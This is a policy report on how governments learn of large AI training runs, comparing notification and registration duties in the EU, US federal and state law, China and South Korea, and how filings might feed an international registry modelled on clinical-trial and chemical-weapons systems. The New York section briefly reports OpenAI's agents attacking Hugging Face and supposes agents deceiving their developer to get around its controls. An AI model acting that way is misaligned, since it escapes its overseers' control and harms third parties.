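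The AI Office began using these powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. None of these requests is known to concern a missed notification.

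Outsiders can't easily judge how well the notification duty works, because they have no official list of models to compare with independent counts such as Epoch AI's. Paragraph 6 of *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or said how many notifications it has received. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which may explain part of the delay. A list of every public model above 10^25 FLOP would probably have between 50 and 100 entries, minus any that developers don't offer in Europe.

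The Commission also depends on developers to calculate their use of computation honestly. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should become able to verify claims about computation and test results. The Commission can demand records once it suspects a false figure, but it needs some reason to suspect one.

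### The federal duty that the United States revoked

Unlike the EU's rules, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered hardware as well as models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing or intending to develop a model using more than 10^26 FLOP had to report to the Department of Commerce "on an ongoing basis". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

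The companies had to describe their current and planned training, their security measures, who held the parameters, and the results of certain safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Both requirements applied whether or not a model was released. This combination of information about training runs and clusters would be the most useful to an international registry, but the order covered only American companies, and the reports went only to the American government.

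The threshold for clusters was 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines, more than 6,000 times the capacity at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. The 50,000 chips in the example, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would reach half the cluster threshold, so the company would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter of any run above 10^26 FLOP, or any qualifying cluster, that they had or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Under the rule, the example company would have declared its run in mid-January 2027 and answered the questions at about the time training began. The Bureau expected no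 more than 15 companies to reach the thresholds.

None of this information would have been public. The Defense Production Act protects confidential business information that the government collects under it. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might worry its executives.

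In January 2024, the department also proposed requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. This would have informed the government of some training runs by foreign companies, which the reporting requirement for American developers did not cover.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the Commerce Department. But the department had not finalised either proposed rule when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. A government can thus ask for advance notice of training runs without much difficulty, but a duty that depends on one president's order can disappear quickly. Other countries would have good reason to want an American duty written into statute before relying on it.

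### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal reporting duty, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it.

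California's SB 53 has no registration requirement, but it does require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The state learns about unreleased models, if at all, through these summaries. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

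New York's RAISE Act includes most of these requirements. It has the same thresholds for computation and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company can therefore write one set of documents for both. New York also requires registration and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

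New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) had reported in September that registration would begin in November. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, to register.

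The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming the company, its New York offices, its major owners and three people officials can contact. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of a model is transferred. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The companies will share the cost of running the scheme.

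No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This rule is stricter than the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, which would require registration only from public release, and it gives the United States its first registration system for frontier AI. But the register covers companies, and the required items do not include the names of models, the size of training runs or the location of clusters. DIGIT could probably add these without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", but nothing published so far suggests that it plans to.

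A company's first registration could still reveal a run. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and it counts computation the developer intends to use. If the example company had never trained anything so large, it would become a frontier developer on 1 March, although the run would not pass 10^26 FLOP until 27 April. Its name would then appear on a public list, and rivals could guess that it had started a large run. If it had registered the previous year for an older model, the new run would require a new statement only if some of the information in the old one had changed.

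The revenue test leaves out a potentially important kind of developer. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, spend it on chips and train a model well above 10^26 FLOP before selling anything. If neither it nor a parent company had revenue, the start-up would not have to register or send summaries about internal use. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover it.

Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue. When a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The disclosure statement seems to be such a document, so the penalty for not registering may be higher. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson would not explain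 how officials would pursue companies that don't register.

For the example run, New York's confidential summaries may matter more than its register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT's guidance makes them due within 30 days after each quarter ends, though a company can agree a different schedule. If in June the company assessed the risks of using its new model internally, it would have to send a summary by 30 July, a month before release. The law doesn't require the summary to include the model's name or computation, so officials might learn that the company had a powerful unreleased model without learning how large it was.

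New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident would limit what these reports reveal. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

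In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, with no known deaths or injuries. Under New York's definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A government that relied on these reports to learn about dangerous models would miss events it would want to know about.

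New York's RAISE Act covers one case that the 2024 design might have missed. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the act had applied to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, the release would have counted as deployment and required a transparency report.

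The public will be able to read the list of companies, the frameworks and the transparency reports. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance. An auditor with access to the company could notice a model that the company had failed to mention, which would help correct the record but would not amount to notice of a training run.

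### What Washington might require next

A federal law could soon replace these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the act would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks. They would also have to hire licensed auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, would certify the auditing organisations.

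The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that companies would report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and would face civil penalties and court orders if they failed to comply. These duties, which cover plans, incidents and audits, would give officials some information about companies' activities, but not advance notice of training runs.

The draft could reduce what governments learn. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would block certain state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers, presumably those of California, New York and Illinois. New York's register might then disappear before its first renewals were due, unless Congress added a similar one to the federal law.

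Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part on frontier developers as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the next version may differ.

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stricter bill that would prohibit developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Developers would have to provide the model's code, parameters and training data on request, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. Because the prohibition applies to deployment, the government might not learn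 of a training run before it ended.

The federal reviews of new frontier models under Trump's June 2026 executive order are voluntary, as Roll Call reports, and so is the accord he signed with six technology companies in September. The example company could tell the federal government about its run in March or August, or not at all.

### China

In China, whether a provider must file depends on who can use its service, not on how much computation was used to train the model. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

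An older rule on recommendation algorithms sets the procedure for the algorithm filing. The company must submit the algorithm's type, its uses and a self-assessment of its compliance within ten working days of starting the service. Generative AI services must also make a separate filing before launch, in which officials examine the training data and the model's answers, largely for illegal or politically sensitive content. Providers whose application only calls a model that has already gone through this process can use a shorter registration.

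The regulator publishes lists of the services and algorithms on file. Failing to file an algorithm can lead to a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for a large company. The regulator can also suspend a service, which is a much more serious threat. Since a company generally can't launch a public chatbot until officials accept its filing, the procedure is closer to licensing than to registration.

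The Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in China. A small company's chatbot may therefore have to go through the whole procedure, while a model trained with 10^27 FLOP for a laboratory's own use does not. This helps explain why the 748 services on file at the end of 2025 far outnumber the world's public models above 10^25 FLOP. Most entries are probably smaller models or new services built on existing ones. A foreign government could use the list to learn a lot about Chinese consumer products, but it would find very little there about Chinese training runs.

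### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses a compute threshold. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training computation exceeds a level set by decree. The government set that level at 10^26 FLOP and added criteria for how advanced and risky the system is. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

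The ministry would learn of the example run only if the system met the other criteria and the Act covered the company's activities. Even then, the company would have to submit the results of its risk management, but the Act does not require notice when a run begins. The report could describe risks during training, but the ministry might well receive it after training ended.

The Act doesn't make these submissions public. If a company fails to comply, the ministry can order it to correct the problem, and ignoring the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. South Korea's reporting threshold resembles the American ones, but its enforcement is much weaker for now.

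### Runs that would escape these laws

Small changes to the example would hide the run from most of these governments. If the company stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would cross only the EU's threshold. If the company neither released the model nor used it to provide a service, the EU and China would probably hear nothing, and the main source of information would be the confidential summaries in California and New York. If the run failed on day 70 and the company abandoned it, the Commission might have received a notification in December, but the American states would have no model to ask about.

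Government laboratories are a larger gap in these rules. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's definition of a developer covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a federal agency that trained its own model would not have to register. These filings would therefore reveal little about a rival country's secret military training run.

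The table's last column gives the earliest point at which each duty would reveal the example run, assuming the revoked and proposed American rules were in force.

| Duty and status | Trigger | What the filing covers | Deadline and recipient | What is public | Maximum penalty | First news of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | More than 10^25 FLOP in total | Model | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows it will; European Commission | A list of models, apparently not yet published | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | By 15 December 2026, before training |
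| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data; clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Training runs, models and clusters | Ongoing; Commerce Department | Nothing | $10,000 or a year in prison | Before training |
| US proposed rule of 2024, never final | 10^26 FLOP; clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Training runs and clusters | Quarterly, including plans for the next six months; Commerce Department | Nothing | As above | Mid-January 2027, before training |
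| California SB 53, in force (Illinois's SB 315 is similar, with audits) | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Released models, risks of internal use, incidents | By release, every three months, and within 15 days of an incident; Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and transparency reports | $1 million per violation | Summer 2027, if a summary reveals the model; otherwise 1 September |
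| New York registration, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Company | Before developing a frontier model, then every two years; DIGIT | List of companies | $1,000 a day, possibly more | 1 March 2027 if the company is new to the register; otherwise none |
| New York reports, from January 2027 | As in California | Released models, risks of internal use, incidents | By release, 30 days after each quarter, and within 72 hours of an incident; DIGIT | Frameworks and transparency reports | $1 million, then $3 million | By 30 July 2027, if a summary reveals the model; otherwise 1 September |
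| Great American AI Act, proposed | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Risk plans, model reports, incidents and audits | Varies by duty; federal and state regulators | Risk plans and model reports | Civil penalties and court orders | Probably at release |
| China's generative AI filing, in force | Public service that can influence opinion | Service and its algorithm | Before launch, with the algorithm due within ten working days after it; Cyberspace Administration | Lists of services and algorithms | Fine of 100,000 yuan for the algorithm filing; suspension of the service | Before a launch in China, if there is one |
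| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | 10^26 FLOP and other criteria | AI system and its risk management | No date tied to the start of training; Ministry of Science and ICT | Nothing required | 30 million won for ignoring an order | Probably after training |

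## Could existing national filings feed one international registry?

The EU, California, South Korea and China already collect filings about AI models or services, and New York will start in January 2027. Copying these filings into one list would be much easier than building a new reporting system by treaty. But a list made from today's filings would mix entries for companies, models and chatbots, and would omit most unreleased models. Most of the authorities also have no clear right to send confidential filings abroad.

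### Do the filings match?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. New York uses the same threshold, as does South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and China has no compute threshold.

Countries that use the same compute threshold can still end up with different lists of models. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the South Korean government believed no model in the world met its standard, although Epoch AI had by then estimated that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The government may have been applying its additional risk criteria, or it may not have accepted an outside estimate. The American statutes count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leave open whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a run near the threshold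 could qualify in one country and not in another.

The unit of registration is harder to reconcile. Suppose a developer has two large models and ten public chatbots in China built on them. The EU would have two notifications, New York's register would list one company, and China could have ten services on file. An international body that added these up would get a meaningless total of 13, because it would be counting models, companies and services together.

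The filings also arrive at different times. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that an EU notification may be due before training is complete. The timing of the American public reports and China's filings depends on the release date, and South Korea's filings have no date tied to training. A combined list would need to mark each model as planned, in training, finished or released. Otherwise readers might assume that a model listed from an EU notification is finished.

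The filings differ most on computation, the most important figure for a registry of training runs. An EU notification includes the estimated computation and how the developer calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The American reports must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, but neither state requires a FLOP figure. Since developers can put all this in an ordinary system card, which they publish with most models anyway, an outsider may not be able to tell which cards the law required.

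### Permission to send filings abroad

European law has the clearest provision for sharing. Authorities should protect trade secrets and national security interests under *Recital 167* of the AI Act, but Article 78 allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have signed agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The article doesn't mention international organisations. The EU could therefore probably share a notification with a South Korean ministry after signing an agreement, but might need a new legal basis to send it to a UN agency.

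California's law is much narrower. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack lets officials share incident reports and employees' warnings with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. Nor does it list summaries of the risks from internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see, among the documents officials may share. It is unclear whether the state could send these summaries even to the federal government.

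New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which the New York State Legislature did not define. The legislature probably had American agencies in mind, because the same paragraph mentions the state's attorney general and its freedom of information law, though in ordinary English the phrase would also cover a foreign ministry. The US Constitution also requires Congress to consent to any agreement between a state and a foreign power. It would be safest for New York to send a summary to the federal government, which could then decide whether to declare the model.

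Neither South Korea's AI Basic Act nor China's filing rules is known to provide for sharing filings with foreign authorities. The national government holds the filings in both countries, so it would not have to obtain them from a state or province first. An international registry could use information that is already public without permission, such as New York's list of companies, the American transparency reports and China's lists of services.

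### Two models, five jurisdictions

Suppose a British company with annual revenue of $50 million trains a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On 4 January 2027 it reserves 20,000 H100 chips in Malaysia, intending to sell the model in Europe. Training starts on 1 February, passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 February and ends on 16 March. On 3 May the company releases the model in Europe, the United States and South Korea, and opens a public chatbot in China.

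The company would have to notify the European Commission by 18 January, because it knew on 4 January that the model would pass the threshold. Neither its small revenue nor publishing the parameters would exempt it. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source developers must also notify. The Chinese regulator would receive a filing about the service before the chatbot opened, but not about the training run. The run would be too small to trigger a filing under the compute thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. California encourages developers to report serious incidents with smaller models, but doesn't require it.

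The other developer is American and has annual revenue of $20 billion. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on its own cluster of 50,000 chips in Texas, using the same assumptions as for the earlier imaginary run:

2 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (50,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4) = 10 million seconds ≈ 116 days

Training runs from 1 February to 27 May. From June, engineers in San Francisco and New York use the model for the company's own research, and the company never plans to release it. The company is already on New York's register because of an older model.

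| Authority | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, small company, released | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, large company, internal use only |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | By 18 January 2027, before training | Probably never |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Never | Summer 2027, if a risk summary reveals the model |
| New York's DIGIT | Never | By 30 July 2027, if a risk summary reveals the model |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Never under the compute threshold | Probably never |
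| Cyberspace Administration of China | Before the chatbot opens | Never |

The larger model took almost seven times as much computation, but governments would learn about it later and less reliably. Two state offices might find out from confidential summaries after training had ended. New York's deadline assumes that the company assesses the risks of internal use in June. California lets a developer set its own reasonable schedule, whereas New York's office must approve any change to the usual three months. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so DIGIT might receive no summary if the engineers all worked in San Francisco.

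South Korea would probably not learn of the internal model even if the company had an office in Seoul. Its Act excludes internal use for experimentation, testing or reference, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

If the small company had trained the larger model and kept it for internal research, none of the five authorities would have received a filing unless something went wrong. The model would exceed every compute threshold, but the company's revenue would be too low to require an entry in New York's register or the summaries on internal use. A list assembled from existing filings would therefore omit models like this one, which are the ones governments know least about.

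### Counting a model once

Releasing the larger model would create the opposite problem, because one model could appear under five authorities and three names. The developer would notify the EU, perhaps under a working name, and publish one report for both California and New York. If the model met South Korea's other criteria, the developer would submit safety results there too. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that South Korea's rules can cover foreign conduct that affects its domestic market. A Chinese chatbot would add another filing under its own brand name.

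Updates would create more duplicates. California and New York require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and a large developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes qualify. For the same amount of work, one company could file two reports and a similar company could file ten.

A common identifier would solve most of this. The first authority to receive a filing would issue a number for the model, and the developer would include it in every later filing, whatever name it gave the model. The number would have to be issued before the model's release, or officials could not connect an early EU notification with the Californian report that followed months later. Training runs would have their own numbers, linked to the model's. For companies, the registry could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that already identifies firms in financial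 markets.

States also need to agree on who declares a model. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* covers both systems trained in a country's territory and those trained by companies based there. Both links are sensible, but under this plan Malaysia and the United Kingdom would both declare the British company's run in Malaysia. The EU, which knows the most about the run, would have neither link to it.

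The most workable rule is that the state where the chips are declares the run, because its officials can visit the data centre and require the operator to provide records. Malaysia would therefore declare the British company's run, and the United States the one in Texas. The developer's home state would confirm the declaration and add the company's details. If a run used clusters in several countries, the country hosting the largest share of the planned computation would declare it, and the others would cite that declaration's number. If the host country hadn't joined the registry, the home state would declare the run instead.

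Current laws can't support this rule, because none of the five jurisdictions requires filings to include the chips' location. For now, the authority with the earliest filing would have to make the declaration and alert the home state. For the British company, that would be the European Commission, acting for the whole EU. Developers send their documents to its AI Office through a secure platform, according to the Commission, so France and Germany would not hold separate filings to declare.

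Sharing could also help the EU enforce its own law. Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if it discovers that the developer should have notified it of the model but didn't. The Commission might discover such a model through a declaration from another country.

### The clinical trials platform

Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials. Companies and universities ran trials in many countries, and trials with disappointing results were less likely to appear in medical journals. Doctors could get a misleading picture of a treatment because they didn't know which trials existed. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and the World Health Organization set up its International Clinical Trials Registry Platform.

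Sponsors register clinical trials in national or regional registries, not with WHO. WHO recognizes a registry as primary only if it meets WHO's standards on matters such as content, quality and public access. The primary registries and ClinicalTrials.gov, the large American registry, regularly send their records to WHO's central portal, where anyone can search them together.

Entries in clinical trial registries are comparable because the registries collect the same minimum data set, which now has 24 items. Several of these have an obvious equivalent for AI. The primary sponsor corresponds to the developer, the date of first enrolment to the start of training, the target number of participants to the planned FLOP, and the recruitment status to the status of the run. Trial registries can ask for more than the minimum, and countries could do the same in an AI registry.

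The platform also had to handle duplicates, since a trial with hospitals in four countries may appear in several registries. Sponsors can obtain a Universal Trial Number early in planning and give it to every registry. The data set also has a field for other identifying numbers, and the portal uses such numbers to group records of the same trial. This works only when sponsors enter the numbers correctly.

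Its entries have proved much less complete and timely than the design suggests. Sponsors should register before enrolling the first participant, but many have registered afterwards, when they may already know something about the results. Entries can also stay out of date long after a trial has ended. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report results under American law. Only 41 per cent had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64 per cent had reported at all. These figures cover only one of the national registries that supply the portal, but the portal can't contain results that sponsors never gave to those registries.

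The clinical trials platform is still the best available model for combining AI filings, because it let countries keep their own registries and agree only on a core set of information. Combining AI filings would be harder for two reasons. Much of an AI registry would be confidential, so researchers would be less able to find mistakes and embarrass developers, as they can embarrass sponsors using public trial records. Sponsors also have a strong reason to register, because they want to publish their results and journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials. Journals have no such leverage over a developer that wants to keep its model secret.

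### The smallest common record

The smallest record that existing filings could supply has six fields, and even these would have gaps.

| Field | What current filings provide |
|---|---|
| Developer | Available from all five authorities |
| Name of the model, system or service | Usually available, but the unit differs and New York's register lists only companies |
| Status and release date | Release dates from California and New York; earlier notice from the EU; launches in China |
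| Computation | An estimate from the EU; at most a sign that the model passed 10^26 FLOP from California, New York and South Korea; nothing from China |
| Authority and filing date | Available from all five authorities |
| Identifier | Each authority could add its own; no common number yet |

The British company's model would have a fairly good entry, with a developer, a name, an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a filing date in January. The American company's internal model would probably have no entry, or one with only the developer's name. The registry would therefore be a directory of released models. Officials could use it to find the right person after an incident, but could rarely use it to learn which models were in training.

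Officials could improve the record somewhat without new legislation. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes, so it could ask for a model's identifier and the computation used to train it. The Commission could standardise what developers include in their notifications. South Korea has used a ministerial notice to specify which systems' safety results must be submitted, and could perhaps change the submission form in the same way.

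The most important improvements would need new legislation in at least some countries:

- notice before training starts, with the planned FLOP, the starting date and a code for the cluster;
- coverage of models that developers never release, whatever the company's revenue;
- coverage of government and military laboratories;
- a shared method of counting computation;
- a duty to use the common identifier;
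- permission to send confidential entries to an international body.

No country would need everything on this list. The EU already requires early notice and has no revenue test, so it would mainly need to cover internal and military models and gain the right to share filings with an international body. The United States would need a federal law for almost everything on the list, because its federal government currently has no mandatory filings to declare.

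### Mutual recognition or one form

States could make their filings compatible by recognising each other's forms or by adopting the same one. Under mutual recognition, which McKernon and colleagues suggest for national registries, a developer that had filed in South Korea would not have to file again in the EU.

California and New York already have a limited version of recognition. Each may designate a federal law whose rules on incident reports are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rules then complies with the state's. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report, while California may designate federal rules that don't require any report to the state. New York's approach suits a registry better, because recognition without copies would reduce paperwork but leave some authority's records incomplete.

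Recognition works only if the filings contain similar information. If the EU accepted a Californian transparency report in place of its own notification, it would lose both the estimate of computation and the early warning. Developers would also have a reason to file in whichever jurisdiction required the least information. Countries could avoid this by recognising only filings that met a minimum standard, but to set that standard they would have to agree on most of a common form.

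A single harmonised form would make entries comparable from the start but would take longer to negotiate. The choice of forum would affect both speed and legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards. The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration could respond fastest but would have the least legitimacy. A group including both the United States and China would be slower but more legitimate. The global committee run by the standards bodies ISO and IEC would be the most legitimate and the slowest, since it typically revises its standards only every five years.

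The Seoul signatories include the United States, South Korea and the EU, so they could agree on a form covering four of the five jurisdictions here. But a form written without China might be hard to extend to it later. According to the paper, a US-China group is best suited to standards that build mutual trust, such as incident response plans. A short registration form seems to belong in the same category.

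States would do best to combine the two approaches, as WHO did, by agreeing on a short common core of questions, letting each country add its own, and recognizing any filing that contains the core. They should keep the compute threshold out of the form, because better algorithms would probably make the threshold obsolete well before the usual ISO revision.

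## How do company filings become state declarations under existing treaties?

Governments worked out decades ago how to pass information about chemical plants, nuclear material and satellites from companies to other states. In each field, a treaty makes the state answerable to other states, and the state uses national law to hold companies accountable. The systems differ greatly in how much of a company's filing the government passes on and in what happens when the filing is wrong.

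### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make ink, plastics and medicines, so members must declare what their chemical industries make. They send these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Article VI requires the declarations every year, as the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) explains.

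Under Article VII, each state must have a national authority to deal with the OPCW and with other members. It must also pass suitable criminal laws, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a non-profit that helps governments carry out treaties. The convention binds only states, so without these laws a company would have no duty to report to its government.

Although the State Department is formally the national authority, American companies file with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which in 2024 proposed quarterly reports on AI training runs. A company's duties depend on which of the convention's three lists, or schedules, its chemical is on. The thresholds below come from BIS's *Part 713* (Schedule 2), *Part 714* (Schedule 3) and *Part 715* (other organic chemicals), and from CustomsMobile's reprint of the Schedule 1 rules,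 *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 1 Declarations, Advance Notifications, Reports, and Amendments*.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount above which an American site must file |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as nerve agents, with little industrial use | 100 grams in total |
| Schedule 2, such as some ingredients of inks and insecticides | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
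| Schedule 3, such as some ingredients of plastics and batteries | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total |

Suppose a plant in Ohio plans to make 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2027. This Schedule 2 chemical is used in inks and has been used to make mustard gas. The company must file its plan with BIS by 3 September 2026. The United States must declare the plan at least 60 days before the new year (the deadline appears in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*), so American officials have about two months to check it. Since 12 tonnes is more than ten times the filing threshold, OPCW inspectors may visit the plant.

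If the company decides in May to make 15 tonnes instead, it must file again at least 15 days before the increase, because any rise of 20 per cent or more counts as a new plan. The convention requires the state to declare the change at least five days beforehand, so officials have at least ten days to do it. The company then files its actual production by 28 February 2028, and the United States declares it by the end of March.

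The owner, operator or a senior manager of the plant is responsible for the filing. BIS can ask the company questions at any time, and the company has 30 working days to answer under BIS's *Part 711*. If the facts in the filing change, the company usually has 15 days to correct them. Wilfully failing to file can bring a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, while refusing to admit inspectors can cost $25,000 a day, according to BIS's *Part 719*. A knowing violation of either kind can also bring up to a year in prison.

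A company can't withhold a production figure from BIS on the grounds that it is a trade secret. Almost all the production data on the forms for Schedules 2 and 3 count as confidential business information, but a 1998 American law expressly allows the government to give them to the OPCW and to other member states. Most AI laws lack such a permission. BIS's *Part 718* explains how the data are protected. The United States marks facility information "protected", the middle of the OPCW's three levels of secrecy. The OPCW may show some of it to members that ask, and they must guard it at the same level. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret until five years after they leave the organisation. The American public can't obtain the data through a freedom of information request unless officials decide that disclosure is in the national interest.

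Officials also remove some details before sending declarations to the OPCW. They combine companies' imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals into national totals, so the OPCW doesn't learn what each company traded. Schedule 3 producers give only a range for their output, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If a company files information the rules don't require, BIS returns it and keeps no copy.

The Commerce Department's rules don't cover sites run by the Defense and Energy Departments, and BIS's *Part 710* lets other federal agencies exclude their own sites. The convention has no such exception, so the United States still has to declare any relevant activity at those sites. A government that copied this arrangement for AI would need a separate way to collect information from its military laboratories, or it could break the treaty while complying with its own regulations.

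The OPCW can't fine a state that declares late. In 2007 its Executive Council asked members to give warning if they expected trouble meeting a deadline. The organisation also lists the states that file on time. In more serious cases of non-compliance, members can suspend a state's rights under the convention.

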